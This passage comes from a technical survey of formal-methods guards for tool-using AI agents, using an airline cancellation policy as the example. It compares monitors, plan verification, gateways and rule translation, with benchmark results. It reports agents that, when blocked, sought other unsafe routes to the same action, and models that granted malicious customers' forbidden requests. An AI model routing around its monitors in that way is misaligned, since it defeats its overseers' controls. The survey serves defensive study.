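    if it finds one:   run the call, record it and stop
    otherwise:         delete the call and try again
give the model an error message
```

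Suppose the agent has looked up booking B17, which is 20 hours old, and starts to cancel it without checking for flown legs. The model writes `cancel` and then the argument `B17`, which has the right type. Once the call is complete, the software adds it to the trace and queries the solver. The solver returns `unsat` because no continuation can put the check before a cancellation that is already in the trace.

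The software then backtracks by deleting the text back to the start of the tool name and having the model generate again from there. It lowers the probability of the rejected text, so the model is more likely to try something else. If the model now writes `check_flown(B17)`, the solver finds a compliant continuation and the call runs. Agent-C treats every answer other than `sat` as a rejection, so it also rejects a call if the query exceeds the two-minute limit.

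Although this happens during generation, the solver runs only once a call is complete. Until then, the software checks only the call's format and argument types. It could sometimes reject a call sooner. For example, no cancellation can satisfy R2 before the session's first flown-legs check, so until then the software could reject a call as soon as the word `cancel` appears.

Backtracking mainly saves text. Kamath and colleagues ran the small open model Qwen3-8B on airline tasks, once with backtracking and once with a simpler version that discards the whole output and prompts the model again. The agent kept every formalized norm in both cases, but the amount of text differed:

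| Average tokens each time the agent ran | Backtracking | Prompting again |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3,885 | 6,522 |
| Output | 415 | 899 |
| Output that the software rejected | 23 | 498 |

Agent-C's checks also take time. With the larger Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with Agent-C, compared with 333 seconds with no guard.

Backtracking requires the probability of every possible next token, which commercial providers don't reveal. With closed models such as GPT-5, Agent-C therefore has to use the simpler version, which waits for the model to finish, checks the call, and discards it and prompts again if the call fails the check. A runtime monitor does almost the same thing, since it also checks a finished call before running it. The main remaining difference is that Agent-C uses the solver to check whether any compliant continuation exists, though a monitor could do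 that too.

A monitor can also give better feedback. In the published algorithm, each retry with a closed model uses the same prompt, and the model receives an error message only after the retries run out. A model set to give its most likely answer, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in these tests, may therefore well write the same forbidden call several times.

### Why a verified plan still needs a monitor

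He and colleagues added a monitor to Soteria because some norms may remain unproved when the planner runs out of retries, and because the agent may depart even from a fully verified plan. In airline tests with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria without its monitor kept every norm in only 80% of tasks. Nearly all of these plans passed verification, so departures from the plan probably caused most of the breaches.

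Before a call, the monitor tests the tool's precondition. It then adds the call to a copy of the trace, with the result left blank, and tests the norms on that copy. After the call, it retests any norms that depend on the result.

Checking a trace doesn't require a solver because the trace contains actual values. A simple search through the recorded calls can test whether "for every cancellation there is an earlier check" holds. An index built at the start links each tool to its norms, so a lookup call doesn't trigger the cancellation rules.

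If the agent tries to cancel a booking without the flown-legs check, the monitor blocks the call, identifies the norm and returns an instruction to run the check first. The agent can also consult the flowchart of its plan. Without this guidance, a blocked agent may look for another way to do the same thing. Dantas and colleagues cite a τ-bench study in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

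The monitor itself adds almost no delay. With GPT-5.4-mini, the median step took about 1 second with the monitor and 2.5 seconds without it. He and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent making fewer mistakes that it later had to undo.

Planning raises costs in conversations, where Soteria drafts a new plan after each customer message. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost $0.80 on average, compared with $0.32 without guards. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks that each start from a single request, one plan covers the whole task, and the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43 because the agent wasted fewer steps.

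### Trigger rules, verified policy code and gateways

A step-by-step monitor doesn't need a plan, so developers can add one to an existing agent. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for this purpose. Each rule names an event that triggers it, one or more conditions to check, and a response if all the conditions are true. In this style, R2 could look like this:

```
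rule @check_before_cancelling
trigger   cancel
check     no_clean_flown_check
enforce   llm_self_examine
end
```

When the agent is about to cancel, the software evaluates `no_clean_flown_check`, a Python function that a developer or a language model wrote. If the function finds no suitable check in the trace, the software reports the violation to the agent's model, which chooses a different action. The software can instead ask the user, run a predefined action or stop the task.

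AgentSpec's language has no operators for order in time, so the function has to contain all the logic of R2, and AgentSpec doesn't prove that the function is correct. But evaluating the conditions took only 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, in tasks that lasted about 10 to 25 seconds.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) addresses the missing proof by verifying the rule's code before deployment. A language model turns a written request into a Python function and formal conditions the function must meet. For R1, the function could take a booking's age and the flight's status and return whether the agent may cancel the booking.

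The system then refines the function in three stages. First, it asks the user about ambiguities, such as whether the 24 hours start at booking or at payment. If nobody is available to answer, it chooses the most plausible reading. Next, it generates and runs ordinary software tests. Finally, Nagini, a program verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function meets the formal conditions. If Nagini reports an error, the language model uses it to revise the code.

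While the agent works, another language-model call extracts the function's inputs from the agent's data, and the function allows or denies each action. VeriGuard therefore combines a proof made in advance with a check at each step. Its proof covers the rule's code, whereas Soteria's covers the agent's plan. VeriGuard's proof does not cover the inputs that the language model extracts or the order of the agent's later actions.

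Miculicich and colleagues also compared ways of responding to a violation. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash and a benchmark in which attackers try to hijack agents:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
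| Block the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

Explaining the problem without blocking the call let some attacks through, because the agent could still carry out the unsafe action. Blocking the call and explaining why worked best on both measures. Soteria's monitor does the same.

Cloud providers have started to offer similar checks as a service. In *Prove It, Part 2* (2026), Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues describe AWS's version, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. It runs outside the agent, at a gateway that every tool call must pass through. The rules are written in Cedar, an AWS language for access control, and specify who may do what to which resource under which conditions. The gateway blocks a call if no rule permits it or if any rule forbids it. Before deployment, AWS uses automated reasoning to look for faulty rules, such as a permission that never permits anything.

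Because the gateway is outside the agent, a prompt that misleads the model can't switch it off. AWS's examples are all rules about single requests, such as capping refunds or restricting patients to their own records. R1 fits this form if the gateway can get the booking's age and the flight's status from a reliable source. For R2, other software would have to record the check for flown legs and pass its result to the gateway with the cancellation.

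AWS also suggests giving agents a separate reasoning service as a tool, so they can test a planned sequence of steps before acting. This could catch a missing confirmation early. But the agent decides whether to use the tool and what to do with the answer, so the tool can't replace the gateway.

### Required calls and dead ends

Blocking can't enforce R3, because R3 doesn't forbid any call, and refusing to let the session end doesn't send the confirmation. The software therefore needs to check at the end of the task whether the confirmation was sent, and it needs a way to act if it wasn't.

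Agent-C runs its end-of-session check whenever the model writes plain text instead of a tool call. If a confirmation is missing, Agent-C withholds the text and records an error but doesn't send the confirmation. Its whole-session guarantee covers only sessions that end without this error.

In Soteria's strict mode, if the model stops partway through the plan and no user message is waiting, the software prompts it to continue, but the model still has to make the call.

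AgentSpec can make the call itself, because a rule can respond to the end of a task with a predefined action:

```
rule @confirm_cancellation
trigger   agent_finish
check     unconfirmed_cancellation
enforce   invoke_action(confirm, booking_id)
end
```

This works for R3 because the booking number determines the call. It would not work if the duty involved judgement, such as explaining to a supervisor why the agent wrongly cancelled a booking. The developer must also count the task as ended if the customer closes the chat early, because otherwise the rule never runs.

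Even a good end-of-task check can come too late. Suppose the airline also allows only one confirmation message per conversation. A customer changes a seat and then asks to cancel another booking, which is recent and unflown:

| Step | Has the agent broken a norm? | Is a compliant ending still possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the seat | No | Yes |
| Confirm the seat change | No | Yes |
| Cancel the other booking | No | **No** |

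After the cancellation, R3 requires a second confirmation and the new norm forbids it. The agent has reached a dead end, where every continuation breaks a norm, even though each step was allowed at the time. A monitor that checks only whether a call immediately breaks a norm would approve all three steps, then block the second confirmation and report a breach of R3 at the end.

Agent-C would reject the cancellation because the solver would find no compliant continuation. That prevents the breach, but the customer can't cancel a booking that qualifies for cancellation. If the agent had planned both requests together, a verifier could have rejected the plan before the first step. The model could then have left out the seat confirmation, which no norm requires, and kept the one message for the cancellation.

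The solver also doesn't account for the possibility that a later tool call will fail. Suppose a norm says that an agent that cancels a flight to rebook must book a replacement before the conversation ends. Agent-C's norms can't refer to the result of a future call, so they can require the agent to call the booking tool but can't require the call to succeed. The solver would allow the cancellation even if the last seat on the new flight might sell out a minute later. A plan verifier has to consider a failed booking if the booking tool's contract includes that outcome. It would reject a plan that cancels the old flight first and accept one that books the new flight first and cancels the old one only if the booking succeeds.

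### Matching the check to the norm

A developer can choose the checks by going through the norms one at a time:

1. **Do one call and the current facts settle the norm?** R1 is of this kind. Check it at each step, using the database and not the agent's memory of it. A gateway rule is enough if the gateway has the facts.
2. **Does the norm depend on earlier calls?** For R2, use a monitor that keeps the trace. Verifying the plan as well can save the agent a blocked call, but the monitor is what enforces the norm.
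3. **Does the norm require a later call?** For R3, first try to take the duty away from the model. The cancellation tool could send the confirmation itself, or a rule could send it when the task ends. If the model has to make the call, verify that every path of the plan includes it, and check again at the end in case the agent left the plan.
4. **Could an allowed call lead to a dead end?** Look ahead before any such call that is hard to undo. If the model can write out the branches in advance, verify the plan. If it can't, ask a solver whether a compliant continuation exists, and remember that the answer assumes the tools will cooperate.

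This list omits checking during generation because a monitor with the same solver query can enforce everything it does. Checking during generation is worth adding when the developer runs an open model and the agent proposes so many forbidden calls that discarding them wastes substantial compute.

The simple airline desk could do without verified plans if the gateway checked R1, a monitor checked R2 and the cancellation tool had R3 built in. Plan verification becomes worthwhile when customers combine requests, such as cancelling one trip and rebooking another, and the order of the steps determines whether the agent can still comply.

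## How a wrong rule or a wrong fact defeats a correct check

A solver can run at the right time and without error and still approve a cancellation that the airline forbids, because it checks only the formulas and facts it receives. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example in which reversing one comparison sign, from > to <, changes the rule, but the solver returns `sat` for both versions. The result therefore doesn't show which version matches the original text.

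Errors can enter in several places:

| Error | Airline example | What people notice | A test that can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | Nobody wrote a formula for R2 | Nothing | Match every clause of the policy to a formula |
| Rule too loose | The formula permits early cancellations but doesn't forbid late ones | Nothing, until someone audits the cancellations | Ask the solver for a forbidden case that passes |
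| Rule too strict | The formula for R1 omits flights that the airline cancelled | Blocked calls and complaints | Try cases that staff would certainly approve |
| Wrong fact | The checker receives an age of 20 hours instead of 26 | Usually nothing | Compare the extracted facts with the records |
| Wrong tool contract | Cancelling one flight also cancels the return flight | A complaint, perhaps weeks later | Compare the database before and after a test call |

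Rules that are too strict tend to get noticed because customers complain when the agent turns them away. Missing or loose rules don't prompt such complaints. Conformance counts only breaches of formalized norms, so an agent can score 100% while regularly breaking the airline's actual policy.

### A permission that forbids nothing

Suppose a language model translates R1 as "if the booking is at most 24 hours old, the agent may cancel it" and adds the same permission for flights the airline cancelled. Both sentences are true, but neither says anything about an ordinary 26-hour-old booking. To expose the gap, the developer describes the forbidden case and asks whether the rules allow it:

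```
(declare-const age Int)
(declare-const airline_cancelled Bool)
(declare-const may_cancel Bool)

; the loose translation of R1
(assert (=> (<= age 24) may_cancel))
(assert (=> airline_cancelled may_cancel))

; the case that R1 should forbid
(assert (> age 24))
(assert (not airline_cancelled))
(assert may_cancel)

(check-sat)              ; answer: sat
(get-value (age))        ; for example, 25
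```

The solver finds a 25-hour-old booking that the agent may cancel. One formula can replace both of the loose ones:

```
(assert (= may_cancel (or (<= age 24) airline_cancelled)))
```

Between two true-or-false values, `=` means "exactly when", so the same query now returns `unsat`.

Whether the loose version does harm depends on what the checker tests. For a 26-hour-old booking, "you may cancel" doesn't follow from the loose rules, so AWS's checks would rate it SATISFIABLE rather than VALID. Winston and colleagues' checker tests only whether the rules can be satisfied, so it allows the cancellation.

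"Exactly when" is safe only if the list of conditions is complete. If another formula rules out cancellation once a leg has been flown, the two formulas contradict each other for any recent booking with a flown leg.

### Exceptions in another part of the document

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe the system behind AWS's checks and report such a contradiction in Ryanair's refund policy. The policy begins by saying that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Later it lists special circumstances in which they can get one. The language model turned the opening sentence into a rule without exceptions:

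```
if the flight operated and the passenger did not travel,
     then no refund
if the airline denied the passenger boarding,
     then a refund
```

A passenger whom the airline turned away at the gate meets both conditions. The system rated this case IMPOSSIBLE and returned the two rules, so a person could add the exception to the first. But the contradiction appeared only because the model had also translated the exception. If the model had missed the later passage, the rules would have been consistent and the airline would have refused valid claims.

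Some problems lay in the policy itself. It offers a refund when a departure is at least five hours late but doesn't say whether passengers who took the delayed flight qualify, which only the airline can decide.

Revising the rules took several person-hours. On a test of 62 statements and answers about the policy, the system correctly approved 11 and wrongly approved 2 before the revision. Afterwards it correctly approved 20 and wrongly approved none. The test is small, and only about a third of the cases were kept out of the revision.

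### Four attempts at one airline policy

Winston and colleagues tried four ways of translating the τ²-bench airline policy into SMT-LIB:

1. **Direct generation.** A language model wrote the formulas in one go. They often contained syntax errors, undefined symbols and incomplete rules, and were unusable.
2. **Repair from error messages.** The software passed Z3's errors back to the model. This produced 50 to 60 lines of valid code that omitted many essential constraints.
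3. **A commercial tool.** AWS's policy translator produced around 600 lines. A language-model judge put their coverage of the policy at about 95%, but many rules were too loose, including the one for cancellations within 24 hours.
4. **The same tool with manual tuning.** The researchers added prompts that asked for tight constraints, then reviewed the result by hand. They defined missing variables, added time conversions, and ran the benchmark to find loose rules.

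The second attempt left gaps because Z3's error messages don't show when a rule is missing. The 95% figure has a similar weakness, because a judge can count a clause as covered even when its formula is too loose.

He and colleagues produced 33 formulas for the shop and 41 for Toolathlon, besides their 24 for the airline. Each domain took a few hours, mostly spent reading the policy and checking the language model's output. Their clause-by-clause review checks that every enforceable rule about changing data has at least one formula, so it finds missing formulas but can miss wrong ones. They corrected some formulas and added others while auditing their results.

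Both teams therefore adjusted their rules on the same tasks they used to test their agents. This is sensible engineering, but the published results probably overstate how well the rules will work for new customers, who will raise cases that nobody has audited.

Longer documents need far more review. An and colleagues ran their translator on a 274-page document and got 1,467 rules. If He and colleagues spent three hours per domain, reviewing those rules at the same pace would take about 135 hours, plus time to check how rules interact across chapters.

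Generating rules is much faster than reviewing them. In *ActPlane* (2026), language-model agents turned 607 policies for computer systems into rules in 34 minutes. Every rule compiled, and only two policies needed a second try. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) automatically translates an 88-rule policy and covers more of it than the earlier hand-coded guards, which covered 23 rules. Its software also rejects rules that can never apply or that conflict with each other. But the loose version of R1 would pass all these checks, because it would compile, apply to real bookings and conflict with no other rule.

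### How well current models translate

The best-known figures on translation are out of date. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) asked models to describe planning problems in PDDL, a standard language for classical planners. Of GPT-4o's descriptions, 96.1% had valid syntax and 94.4% led to a plan, but only 24.8% described the right problem. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe agents, citing results of 24.8% to 34.2% from a single benchmark.

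Newer models do far better. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* tested several on about 60 small problems of the Planetarium type:

| Model | Correct without an example | Correct with one example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

These figures include up to two rounds of repair, but repair added little for the stronger models. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 96.7% correctly on its first attempt without an example.

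*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) used less tidy language. Employees of a game-testing company wrote 90 goals, most of them without knowing PDDL. Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly. Half of the goals could not be expressed with the available vocabulary, but each model still wrote a formula for two to four of those 45. An airline could have the same problem with the rule "compensate customers who have a genuine complaint". No tool records whether a complaint is genuine, so a model might use the nearest available variable, such as whether the flight was late. The researchers reduced such errors by listing in the prompt the reasons a goal might be inexpressible.

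These tests mostly cover starting situations and goals, while norms restrict what may happen on the way to the goal. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, measured the effect of adding one such restriction. They added a sentence such as "If you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after" to each of 100 block-stacking problems and 100 problems about finding a coin in a house. The models wrote each problem in one of four formal languages, and a solver then looked for a plan.

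The extra sentence often halved the share of correct plans. Even Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model, lost around 30%. When the researchers also replaced the familiar names of blocks and actions with nonsense words, the constraint cut performance by two thirds or more. When the software returned error messages, the models fixed most of the syntax errors. The remaining errors were mainly in meaning, such as a wrongly encoded constraint or a missing predicate.

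Models that planned directly, without writing formulas, also did worse with the constraints, so the added sentences made the problems harder in other ways too. Today's models would probably lose less. Still, a high score on Planetarium is weak evidence that a model can translate R1, R2 and R3, which are more like the added sentences than the original problems.

### Wrong facts

Even when R1 is written correctly, it gives the wrong answer if the booking's age is wrong. Suppose the database stores booking times in UTC, and the software subtracts them from the time in New York, which is five hours behind in winter. A 26-hour-old booking then appears to be 21 hours old, and the solver correctly finds that 21 is less than 24. Every other booking made 24 to 29 hours ago also passes. The robot arm that misjudged the position of its cube broke rules for a similar reason.

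Errors in calculation are fairly easy to find, because a developer can create bookings of known age and compare the results. Checking the facts that a language model extracts from a conversation requires transcripts that people have labelled. The comparison should count errors for each variable separately, since misreading the booking time matters more than misreading the customer's name.

Another remedy is to have several models extract the facts and let a solver compare the results. An and colleagues do this with chatbot answers. Three language models each translate an answer into premises and a claim, and the system approves the answer only if all three translations agree in meaning and the claim follows from the policy. They tested this on 563 answers, three times each, using policies that nobody had reviewed:

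| Method | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% |
| Three translations that must agree | 169 | 10 | 94.4% |
| Three language-model judges that must agree | 366 | 30 | 92.4% |

An and colleagues emphasize soundness, which they define as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. With three translations, the system's soundness rose from 98.4% to 99.4%. But a checker that approves nothing would score 100%, and much of the gain came from approving fewer answers. The share of valid answers it approved fell from 28.0% to 14.9%, and its approvals were only slightly more reliable than before.

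Comparing translations also can't correct a customer's false claim, so facts should come from tools where possible. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an in-car assistant that works this way. Under one of its rules, when the driver turns on the air conditioning, the software fetches every window's position and creates a duty for each window open beyond a threshold of 20, without using a language model to determine which windows are open.

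### Tools that do something else

The system of He and colleagues aborts when a tool's result contradicts the tool's contract, but it can't catch a side effect that is missing from the result. If the tool returns only "cancelled", the system can't detect that the tool also cancelled the return flight.

A developer can find such side effects by copying the database, calling the tool on the copy and listing every record that changed. Any change that the contract doesn't mention is either a fault in the tool or a gap in the contract. The tests should include calls that fail, because a tool that times out may already have cancelled the booking. The developer also needs to rerun the tests after every update to the tool, because an update can make an accurate contract wrong even if the agent and its rules stay the same.

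### Testing the rules themselves

Test cases are the simplest way to find a wrong formula. *TellOnce* (2026), a system that learns rules from people's corrections to coding agents, generates three to nine cases for each rule it can check automatically, including cases that comply with the rule, violate it, or fall outside it. A separate reviewer examines the check and the cases without seeing the expected answers. For R1, the cases could include bookings that are 3, 24 and 25 hours old, a 26-hour-old booking on a flight the airline cancelled, and a seat change. The loose formula gets only the 25-hour-old booking wrong, so a test set containing only customers who qualify would miss the error.

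The developer can also plant errors to see whether the tests catch them. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) uses 120 permissions deliberately made too broad, for example by replacing a patient's ID number with the whole patient record. It also uses 610 unchanged rules to measure how often the review raises a false alarm.

A language model is a risky substitute for a human reviewer. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, a model judging whether each translation matched its source agreed with people in only 13 of 24 cases. People also disagree about ambiguous sentences, so some disagreements point to a problem in the policy.

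*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* uses disagreement between translations to find such sentences. A language model formalized each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times, and Z3 found that the five versions weren't all equivalent for 12 requirements. One of these required the fluid's temperature to be between 33 and 40 °C, and its versions differed on whether exactly 33 °C was allowed. The model then rewrote the 12 sentences until all five translations of each agreed. A person still has to confirm the new wording, because agreement shows only that the sentence is now clear.

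The same system has the solver ask four questions about the finished rules:

- **Consistency:** Can all the rules be true together?
- **Vacuousness:** Can the situation that triggers a rule ever occur?
- **Violatability:** Is it possible to break the rule?
- **Redundancy:** Do the other rules already guarantee it?

The solver's answers need interpretation. It flagged one requirement about low blood pressure in the machine's venous line as redundant, because another requirement said that the pressure must stay well above the limit. But the first requirement may still be necessary if the pressure drops anyway, just as R4 is necessary at the airline desk after a wrongful cancellation.

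The loose version of R1 passes all four tests. It is consistent, its trigger occurs every day, an agent could break it by refusing to cancel a recent booking, and no other rule implies it. It would also stay the same if translated into English and back into logic, because "if the booking is at most 24 hours old, you may cancel" produces the same formula. All 64 dialysis requirements passed this round-trip test. The system also detected 249 of 256 planted faults, but only by comparing each faulty requirement with the original model, and an airline translating its policy for the first time has no correct model to compare with.

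What exposes the loose rule is a question about a specific outcome. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents a tool for asking such questions about policies in CEL, a language for short conditions such as access rules. The developer writes what to assume and what must then be true, and Z3 searches for a counterexample. In Google's example, nobody without approval or administrator rights should be able to start a program in production. The tool finds that one condition admits any program with special privileges, and returns a request that exploits it. For R1, the question would be:

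```
assume:   age > 24
          airline_cancelled == false
assert:   result == false
```

Google's example policy also ends with a default of `false`, so it rejects any case that no condition covers. With the same default, R1 could still have a condition that is too broad, but it couldn't leave the 26-hour booking undecided by failing to cover it.

The tool can also compare two versions of a rule. In another example, someone rewrites a condition that opens ports 80 and 443 only in production but drops a pair of brackets, which opens port 443 everywhere else too. After adding an exception for business class, the airline could check whether the old and new rules agree for every other passenger.

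These questions are only as reliable as the person or program that writes them. If one language model misreads "within 24 hours" as "within 24 hours of departure" and writes both the rule and the question from that reading, Z3 will confirm that they match. Someone who knows the policy should therefore write the questions from the original text before seeing the formulas.

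## How much formal checking improves compliance and task completion

A checker with imperfect rules can still improve an agent's behaviour. Several teams have measured the improvement, and their results depend on which of three measures they use. Conformance counts tasks completed or not, as long as no rule was breached. Raw completion counts tasks done correctly, even if a rule was breached. The safe success rate counts tasks done correctly without a breach.

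Suppose an airline agent handles ten requests and completes six. In two of those six, it breaks a norm by canceling a booking without checking whether any leg has been flown. It also breaks a norm in one of the four requests it fails to complete. Its conformance is 70%, its raw completion rate is 60%, and its safe success rate (requests completed without breaking a norm) is 40%.

Now suppose a checker blocks every breach. After one blocked cancellation, the agent does the missing check and tries again, but after the other it gives up. It completes five requests, all without a breach, so its conformance is 100% and the other two measures are both 50%. Raw completion alone would make the checker look harmful, and conformance alone would not show that half the requests remain unfinished.

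The term "utility" can be misleading because Kamath and colleagues use it to mean safe success, while He and colleagues use it to mean raw completion. VeriPlan's user study and RoboGuard's attack tests don't report a safe success rate.

### What changed when researchers added a checker

Winston and colleagues ran the 50 airline tasks four times each, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and GPT-4o extracting the facts for the solver. With the solver, 29% of the agent's write calls were invalid, compared with about half without it. The agent also made slightly fewer correct writes with the solver, but its overall success rate was about the same or a little higher.

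Consistency improved more clearly. The benchmark's pass^k score is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent trials, so an unreliable agent's score drops quickly as k grows. From k = 1 to k = 4, the score fell by 40% without the solver and by 26% with it.

Although the solver is meant to block forbidden calls, 29% of the writes were still invalid. Winston and colleagues don't break the figure down, but part of the explanation is probably how they counted. They appear to treat a write as valid only if the benchmark expected it. An agent that books the wrong flight for a customer makes an invalid write but may break no rule, in which case a policy checker would not block it. Other invalid writes could come from the weaknesses described earlier: GPT-4o can misread a fact, a missing fact lets a call through, and some rules may still be too loose.

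Agent-C takes its facts from the trace and the database, and its agents broke no formalized norm. Kamath and colleagues tested it three times on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from the original τ-bench. They added 34 adversarial tasks, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5.

Those averages combine ordinary and adversarial tasks, on which results differ a lot. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed in 93% of ordinary retail tasks but only 24% of adversarial ones. It did what the malicious customer wanted in 29% of the adversarial tasks. With Agent-C, no model did what the malicious customer wanted in any test.

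He et al. compared Soteria with four alternatives on 207 tasks (50 airline, 114 retail and 43 from Toolathlon). Each of four models attempted each task once. One alternative had no guardrail, one used a language model to judge each call, and two were rule-based runtime monitors, including AgentSpec. Soteria's conformance was always 100%, while no alternative exceeded 93%. Soteria also had the highest safe success rate for every model on every benchmark, by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points.

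The table compares both systems with unguarded agents. Each cell gives the percentage without the system and then with it.

| System and tasks | Model | Conformance | Raw completion | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, retail | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 → 100 | Not reported | 76.5 → 80.5 |
| Agent-C, airline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0 → 100 | Not reported | 42.0 → 43.5 |
| Agent-C, retail | GPT-5 | 91.9 → 100 | Not reported | 71.0 → 73.6 |
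| Agent-C, airline | GPT-5 | 71.3 → 100 | Not reported | 38.0 → 42.8 |
| Agent-C, retail | Qwen3-8B | 23.5 → 100 | Not reported | 11.3 → 42.1 |
| Soteria, airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 64.0 → 100 | 48.0 → 60.0 | 34.0 → 60.0 |
| Soteria, airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0 → 100 | 64.0 → 88.0 | 52.0 → 88.0 |
| Soteria, retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.7 → 100 | 53.5 → 90.4 | 46.5 → 90.4 |
| Soteria, Toolathlon | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.8 → 100 | 16.3 → 9.3 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
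| Soteria, Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.8 → 100 | 30.2 → 18.6 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

Agent-C helped the small Qwen model far more than the two large ones, whose rates of safe task completion rose by only 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points. The large models may have completed fewer tasks overall. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 safely completed 42% of the airline tasks and broke a norm in another 30%. If it also completed most of that 30%, its total completion rate was well above the 43.5% it reached with Agent-C.

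With Soteria, all four models completed more airline and retail tasks by either measure. However, the airline tasks suit a guard well. *PolicyGuard* classes 24 of the 50 as tasks the agent has to refuse, and blocking a forbidden write helps the agent pass these.

This advantage is smaller on Toolathlon, where tasks involve files, documents and terminals, and the agent usually has to produce something. Without a guardrail, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks but broke a norm in eight of those. With Soteria, it completed eight, all without a breach. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed seven tasks without a guardrail, two of them without a breach, and four with Soteria, all without a breach. Whether that is an improvement depends on the norms. Many of the Toolathlon formulas concern good practice, such as reading a file back after writing it, so a user might well prefer 13 finished tasks to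 eight.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tests a runtime monitor whose rules are written in the proof language Lean, using five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. Raw completion fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the monitor only refused calls, and to 70.9% when it also gave the reason. The second drop was not statistically significant.

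Stricter permissions reduced task completion much more. In a separate test on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the monitor allowed agents to read the customer's records but not to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. An agent with no write tools would have provided much of the same protection.

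Soteria's planning made an airline task 1.7 to 6.7 times as expensive as with an unguarded agent, depending on the model. The increase is smaller when measured per safely completed task. For Claude Haiku 4.5, that cost actually fell with Soteria, from about $0.25 to $0.19, because so many of the unguarded runs failed or broke a norm. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from about $0.61 to $0.90.

### How much comes from verifying the plan

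On the 50 airline tasks, He and colleagues added Soteria's components one at a time. The first row below comes from their main experiment, in which the agent had no plan.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: breaches | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | Gemini 3 Flash: breaches | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 29 | 34% | 25 | 28% |
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
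| Verified plan | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| The same with the runtime monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying the plan before execution removed only three breaches for each model. That reduction could be due to chance, since the number of breaches by unguarded GPT-5.4-mini agents had a standard deviation of about four across five runs. Having a plan at all made a bigger difference than verifying it for GPT-5.4-mini, but not for Gemini 3 Flash. The monitor removed all the remaining breaches and raised safe success by 10 points for one model and 24 for the other.

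Static verification may still be useful despite these results. A verified plan gives the agent a compliant route to follow after the monitor blocks a call, which may be why completion rose when the monitor was added. Testing this would require running the monitor with an unverified plan or no plan, and this experiment includes neither. The airline formulas also contain no duties like R3, so plan verification should matter more for an airline whose rules include them.

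The comparison with AgentSpec roughly shows what a monitor can do without a plan. Over five airline runs with GPT-5.4-mini, AgentSpec averaged 48.0% safe success and Soteria 50.8%, with overlapping confidence intervals, though Soteria had only three planning retries instead of the usual eight. AgentSpec's conformance was 91.2%, even though He and colleagues had translated their own formulas into its rules. For this model, Soteria's clearest advantage over the simpler monitor was stopping the few remaining breaches.

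Plans also helped Claude Opus 4.6 carry out the required action. In retail tasks that required a write, the unguarded agent made the expected call only 57% of the time. In one exchange request, it looked up the customer, the order and the product, repeated several of those lookups, and then transferred the customer to a human. With Soteria, it made the exchange. A plan that ends in a specific call apparently prompted the model to make that call, which accounts for much of the jump from 46.5% to 90.4%. A good plan might have had the same effect without verification.

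### What a score of 100% means

Soteria and Agent-C block calls that would violate their formulas, and the researchers then use formulas to count violations. If they use the same formulas for both, the compliance score should be 100% unless the software has a bug or a duty is still unfulfilled when the conversation ends. The result still shows that enforcement worked over hundreds of conversations and that the agents could complete tasks under it, but it can't show that they obeyed the airline's written policy.

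Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail formulas from the policy, and the small Qwen agent again reached 100% conformance. That figure alone is no evidence that Claude translated the policy well. The agent also completed 42.1% of the tasks, the same share as with the handwritten formulas, which is better evidence because the benchmark judges completion separately.

A fairer test grades the agent by rules that the guard didn't enforce. *NOMOS* does this on τ²-bench. Its gate enforces rules compiled by a language model, and a separate set of handwritten rules determines how many writes broke the policy:

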